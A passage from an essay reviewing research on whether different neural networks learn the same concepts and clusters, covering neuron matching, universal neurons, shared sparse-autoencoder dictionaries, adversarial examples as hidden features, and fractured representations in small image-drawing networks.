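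Shi and colleagues measured how fast agreement fades as networks are compared on larger pools of captioned photographs, from 256 to 16,384. In an artificial case where the networks share fixed categories but arrange the members of each independently, multiplying the pool by ten divides the agreement score by ten. For vision and language models, it divided the score by about 3.7. The networks must therefore share some finer groups within the broad ones, like the robins and sparrows on Yudkowsky's map. But smoothly varying data could also produce a gradual decline, and none of these studies checked whether the space between neighbouring groups is empty.

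The disagreement about distances is harder to reconcile with the view if everyone is supposed to share a single thingspace with fixed distances. Yudkowsky's version took its distances from how similar things seem to people, and these networks evidently don't all get the same distances, whether from people or from the world. The disagreement fits much better with the weaker version, on which clusters depend on which properties a learner weights most. Two networks with the same directions but different weights, like the pair that sorted words by language and by kind, would each have real clusters, but different ones.

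Neighbour scores can't test Wentworth's prediction that two networks with the concept *dog* will place its boundary in the same place. Two networks can rank the neighbours of a typical dog quite differently and still classify exactly the same animals as dogs.

### Shared training data

Networks might also agree because they learned from the same material. Koepke and colleagues say the broad agreement they found is to be expected from overlapping internet data. Usama and Chang cite Li and colleagues (2025), who identify overlap in data and tasks as a cause of similarity between networks.

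The rates at which agreement fades are consistent with this. When the pool grew tenfold, scores barely changed for two copies of a Pythia model that differed only in their random seeds. They fell by about 40% for pairs of vision models and about 73% for vision models paired with language models. Agreement fell faster when the networks' training had less in common. But the inputs to those networks also shared less information, because a caption leaves out much of what is in a picture, so these figures can't separate the two explanations.

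Shared training text could easily explain why two language models agree, but it explains less of the agreement between a language model and the vision model DINOv2. People tend to photograph and write about the same things, such as dogs, cars and famous buildings. This could explain why the same categories are common in both kinds of data, but it less easily explains why two dogs that a vision model represents similarly also tend to have similar descriptions. The simplest explanation is that the dogs are alike and that both the photographs and the descriptions reflect this.

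Networks that learn to predict how an environment behaves, known as *world models*, can be compared without relying on human descriptions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports evidence that different world models of the same environment converge, within limits set by their design. However, these networks also share their data, because they learn from the same environment. A stricter test would train networks of the same design on separate sources, such as photographs taken by people and footage from cameras that nobody aimed, and compare them with untrained copies. Shared data would be the better explanation if the broad groups disappeared, but people's choices about what to record could not explain any groups that remained.

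## Features that are particular to a network or foreign to people

Networks can agree on which items are near each other and still contain features that look odd. Some features turn up in one network but not in another trained on the same data, which counts against claim 4, that different learners find the same clusters. Others turn up in many networks although people don't notice them. These features support claim 4 but count against claim 5, that human words mostly match the clusters.

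### Matching one unit with another

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of an image classifier on ImageNet photographs, each starting from different random weights. All four reached almost the same accuracy, just under 59%. For each unit in one network, they then looked for the unit in the same layer of another network whose responses correlated best with its own across many images. A correlation of 1 means two units' responses rise and fall exactly together, even if one responds more strongly.

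In the first layer, 17% of units had no partner in the other network with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers and fell to 75% in the fifth. But single units may be the wrong thing to compare. If one network uses six units to represent faces and another uses five, one-to-one pairing leaves the sixth with an almost unrelated partner. Li and colleagues therefore also predicted each unit from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty for using many. In the first layer, which has 96 units, an average of 4.7 units gave a reasonable prediction. In the second layer, 2.5 were enough. Small groups of units carried similar information in both networks even where individual units differed. The predictions were poor in the higher layers, and Li and colleagues could not explain why.

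*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) compared eight image networks with different designs and tasks, including three that generate pictures. Two units matched if each was among the other's five best-correlated units. This typically produced about 50 shared concepts, such as heads, hands, shirts, contours and shading. The method didn't use human labels. However, most of the networks had trained on ImageNet, so shared photographs could explain part of the overlap.

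Mutual choice is also a weak standard by itself, because the two units with the highest correlation overall always choose each other, however low that correlation is. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, therefore ran the matching on untrained networks too, and found few matches and no consistent increase with size. In trained language models of up to 30 billion parameters and image models of up to 5 billion, the number of matches grew in proportion to the number of neurons raised to a power of about 0.5 to 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a network with ten times as many neurons has only about four times as many matches. Bigger networks therefore have more neurons in common, but a larger share of their neurons have no match.

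### What a rotation hides

Only a small share of neurons match across networks, even when the networks have the same design and training data. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights. For each neuron, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four models, using 100 million tokens of text, and averaged the four values. They then subtracted the average they got after randomly rotating the other models' neurons, which replaces each neuron with a mixture of many. They called a neuron *universal* if the difference was above 0.5.

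Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2, or about 1.3%, counted as universal, compared with 4.2% in the small GPT-2 and 1.3% in a small Pythia model. Some universal neurons respond to a particular letter, to a comma in the previous token, or to medical text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that universal neurons appear early in training, that over 80% remain universal at later stages, and that removing them makes the model's predictions significantly worse.

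The other 95–99% of neurons may still represent concepts that other networks share, because two networks can combine the same properties differently. Suppose one network has a unit for whether a word refers to a bird and another for whether it is French, and that the two properties are independent and have equal variance. A second network's units represent *bird + French* and *French − bird*, each divided by √2. Every unit in the first network then has a correlation of 0.71 or −0.71 with each unit in the second. If each unit in the second network were an equal mixture of 100 independent properties, the correlations would be only 0.1 or −0.1, and no unit would seem to have a counterpart.

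But the second network's space is the first one's rotated by 45 degrees, so all the distances, and therefore all the clusters, are the same. A low rate of matching units is therefore very weak evidence against claim 4. Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the first layers of their networks, which shared small subspaces but divided them among units differently.

The universal neurons still need explaining, because a random rotation would destroy them. Dravid and colleagues suggest that the most useful features get a neuron nearly to themselves, while the rest share neurons in ways that vary between networks. This would fit Gurnee and colleagues' observation that most non-universal neurons have inputs spread in a bell curve, as expected if each added up many unrelated features. It also predicts that shared neurons become more selective in larger networks, and Dravid and colleagues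 found that they do. On this account, the share of matches falls because there is more mixing, which needn't mean that large networks' concepts are less widely shared.

### One dictionary for several models

Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo this mixing, so one could compare networks by matching entries in the dictionaries the autoencoders learn, instead of matching neurons. But two dictionaries fitted to the same network differ, so a mismatch between two networks may come from the autoencoders rather than the networks. Two studies from 2026 avoid this problem by fitting a single dictionary to several language models.

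*SharedSAE* (2026) fitted one shared dictionary to four models with about a billion parameters each. It rebuilt each model's activations nearly as well as a dedicated dictionary would, and the same entries were active in different models more consistently than when researchers fitted separate dictionaries and matched them afterwards. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) used a dictionary of 32,768 entries, with up to 32 active at a time. For the same text, the entries active in both of two models made up 59–61% of those active in either. The two models therefore shared about 24 of their 32 active entries, whereas random choices from the dictionary would share 0.03 on average. One entry responded to numbers and another to various nationality words. A fifth model, OLMo, did equally well even though it was not used to train the dictionary.

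This is much more agreement than the neurons suggested, but the method helps to produce it. An adapter translates each model's activations into a common space, so the overlap partly measures how good the translation is. The models were also trained on much of the same kind of text. The results show that one vocabulary can describe several models, but not that each model would have developed it independently.

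Some features are probably particular to one network. Li and colleagues found units in one network with no counterpart in another, and thought these were rare features that networks don't always learn in training. Missing concepts like these only slightly weaken claim 4. Different boundaries for the same concept would weaken it more, but unit matching can't detect them reliably, because mixing could equally produce a low correlation.

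### Learning from labels that look wrong

Image classifiers have a well-known weakness. By changing the pixels of a dog photograph so slightly that people see no difference, an attacker can make a classifier call it a cat. Researchers call such pictures *adversarial examples*, and had mostly regarded them as malfunctions. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many of them exploit real patterns in photographs that classifiers use and people don't. Their main experiment had six steps:

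1. Train an ordinary classifier on labelled photographs.
2. Choose a new class for each training photograph, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as "cat" for every dog.
3. Adjust the pixels slightly until the classifier assigns the photograph to its new class.
4. Replace the old label with the new one. To a person, the labels now look wrong.
5. Train a second network from scratch on these pictures alone.
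6. Test the second network on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

These are the second network's scores on two standard collections, with those of a normally trained network for comparison:

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

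CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. The last row is the most striking, because a network that learned only what people can see in those pictures would call dogs "cats" and get nearly every ordinary photograph wrong.

Something similar could happen at the blegg factory if bleggs had ridges too fine for the workers to notice and rubes had equally fine dimples. Suppose someone cut ridges into the rubes and labeled them "blegg", then cut dimples into the bleggs and labeled them "rube". A machine that learned from these objects to go by the ridges would sort ordinary bleggs and rubes correctly, and the workers would not understand how.

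Ilyas and colleagues call a feature *useful* if it correlates with the correct label, and *robust* if it stays useful after the worst small change an attacker could make. The hidden patterns are useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, whether or not it is robust. Ilyas and colleagues write that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature.

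They also connect this to the choice of distance, using a simplified model in which two classes have bell-shaped distributions. Say bleggs average 5 on a visible property, with a standard deviation of 5, and 0.5 on a hidden one, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Rubes average −5 and −0.5, with the same spreads, and within each kind the two properties are independent. The best classifier weights each property by its average among bleggs divided by its variance, which gives

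score = 0.2 × visible + 50 × hidden,

and it calls anything with a positive score a blegg. The average blegg scores 26. If someone lowers its hidden property by 1, it scores −24 and becomes a "rube", although the average rube is about 10 units away.

The object has hardly moved in straight-line distance, but it has moved ten standard deviations of the hidden property, across a gap that contains almost no objects. Someone who could measure only the visible property would find no gap, because two equal bell curves whose centres are two standard deviations apart merge into a single hump. Features that people can't perceive could therefore separate clusters in the world more clearly than the features we can perceive.

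### Whether the hidden features are real

Other networks seem to use many of the same hidden features. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, even those with different designs and training samples. Ilyas and colleagues trained five designs on fixed-rule pictures that they had altered to fool the network ResNet-50. ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the designs that had learned more from these pictures. Five designs is a small sample, but this result would be expected if the networks share features.

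Preetum Nakkiran constructed some adversarial examples that don't transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that these examples don't use predictive features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them *adversarial bugs*, meaning blind spots in one particular set of weights. Shi and colleagues note that researchers have also proposed superposition as a cause of adversarial vulnerability. Interference between a network's directions could plausibly produce errors specific to that network, but it would not by itself explain why a new network can learn to recognise ordinary dogs from the altered pictures.

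Another objection is that the alterations may contain faint traces of features people can see. Turning a dog into a "cat" might add a little of what makes cats look like cats, and the second network could learn from that. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found that it accounts for a small amount of accuracy when the new classes are random. It doesn't explain the fixed-rule result well, because the much stronger visible features there all point to the wrong class.

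The hidden features may also be less foreign than they seem. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them respond to small but highly predictive parts of familiar things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. People have words for these parts but give them less weight than the networks do. Alternatively, the features may respond to patterns with no connection to the animals, perhaps produced by how someone collected the photographs. Like the unlucky wiggins, those patterns would be real regularities in the data that don't exist in the things the data describe.

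*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) sets a higher standard. It argues that if hidden features were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone, not just how to pick the right label. This standard is reasonable for the cluster view too, since a good category is supposed to help predict many things. A pattern that predicts only the label in one collection of photographs would be a poor basis for a new word.

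I think this evidence weakens claim 5 less than the title of the original paper suggests. The hidden features predict "dog" and "cat", which are human categories, so they show that networks can identify familiar groups using unfamiliar features. They do not reveal a large cluster of animals that no language names. They are evidence against the stronger idea that the *dimensions* of a network's space match the properties people notice, and against Yudkowsky's stipulation that distance should follow apparent similarity. They do not weaken claim 1, that the data contain dense clusters. If the patterns belong to the animals, they support it slightly, because more properties then go together than people can see.

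### The same picture from different insides

Ilyas and colleagues' networks respond to different features than people do. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that respond identically to every input but have very different internal representations.

Kumar and colleagues study tiny networks. Each receives the position of a pixel (its two coordinates and its distance from the centre) and returns a colour, so running it on every position draws one picture. The response of any internal unit to every position is also a picture, which makes the whole network easy to inspect. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing which ones should have offspring. Kumar and colleagues took the same design, gave it new random weights, and trained it by gradient descent, the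 standard method of small corrections, until it drew nearly the same skull.

In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. Changing a single weight can widen the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the units show irregular patches, symmetry appears only at the output, and changing a weight distorts the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation *fractured*, because it splits one regularity into unconnected pieces, and *entangled*, because features that should be independent affect each other.

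A rotation could in principle make an orderly network look like this by hiding shared units. Kumar and colleagues consider that unlikely here, because the difference between the two networks remained when they examined the activations' main directions of variation instead of individual units, and when they changed the weights in random directions instead of one at a time.

In the terms of thingspace, the points here are pixel positions. If every unit's picture is symmetric, the left eye and the right eye have the same activations, so the bred network places them together. The trained network keeps them apart until the end. The two networks perform equally well but group things differently, which should be unusual if claim 4 is right. This also counts against claim 2, that a learner will find the groupings just by doing its task well. It does not count against claim 1, because the skull is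 symmetric whether or not a network represents the symmetry.

It is doubtful how far this applies to larger networks. The skull network is trained on every possible input and is never given a new one, so it incurs no penalty for representing the two eyes as unrelated. People chose the bred network's ancestors over many generations, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that people are drawn to symmetry and other regularities, so its tidy parts may reflect human taste as much as the structure of skulls.

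The evidence from large models is about behaviour, and much of it is old. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but got ten for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 gets both right. Kumar and colleagues note that its arithmetic may have become unified, or it may only have enough separate rules to cover more cases. They present the wider claim as a hypothesis.

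Later work suggests that fracture isn't inevitable. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained one network to compress another's activations, and rewarded the other for making them easy to compress. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly developed visibly more regular units. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) links orderly internal structure to keeping old skills while learning new ones.

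Sheppard and colleagues also tried their method on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at 97 as hours do at 12. A small network with an ordinary language-model design, trained with weight decay, fitted its training examples in fewer than 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to solve examples it had not seen. Regular patterns formed gradually inside it over that time. The compression reward cut the number of steps about twelvefold in the median case, not counting the training of the second network. Ordinary training can therefore find the underlying regularity when new cases depend on it, though perhaps long after the network performs perfectly on its training data.
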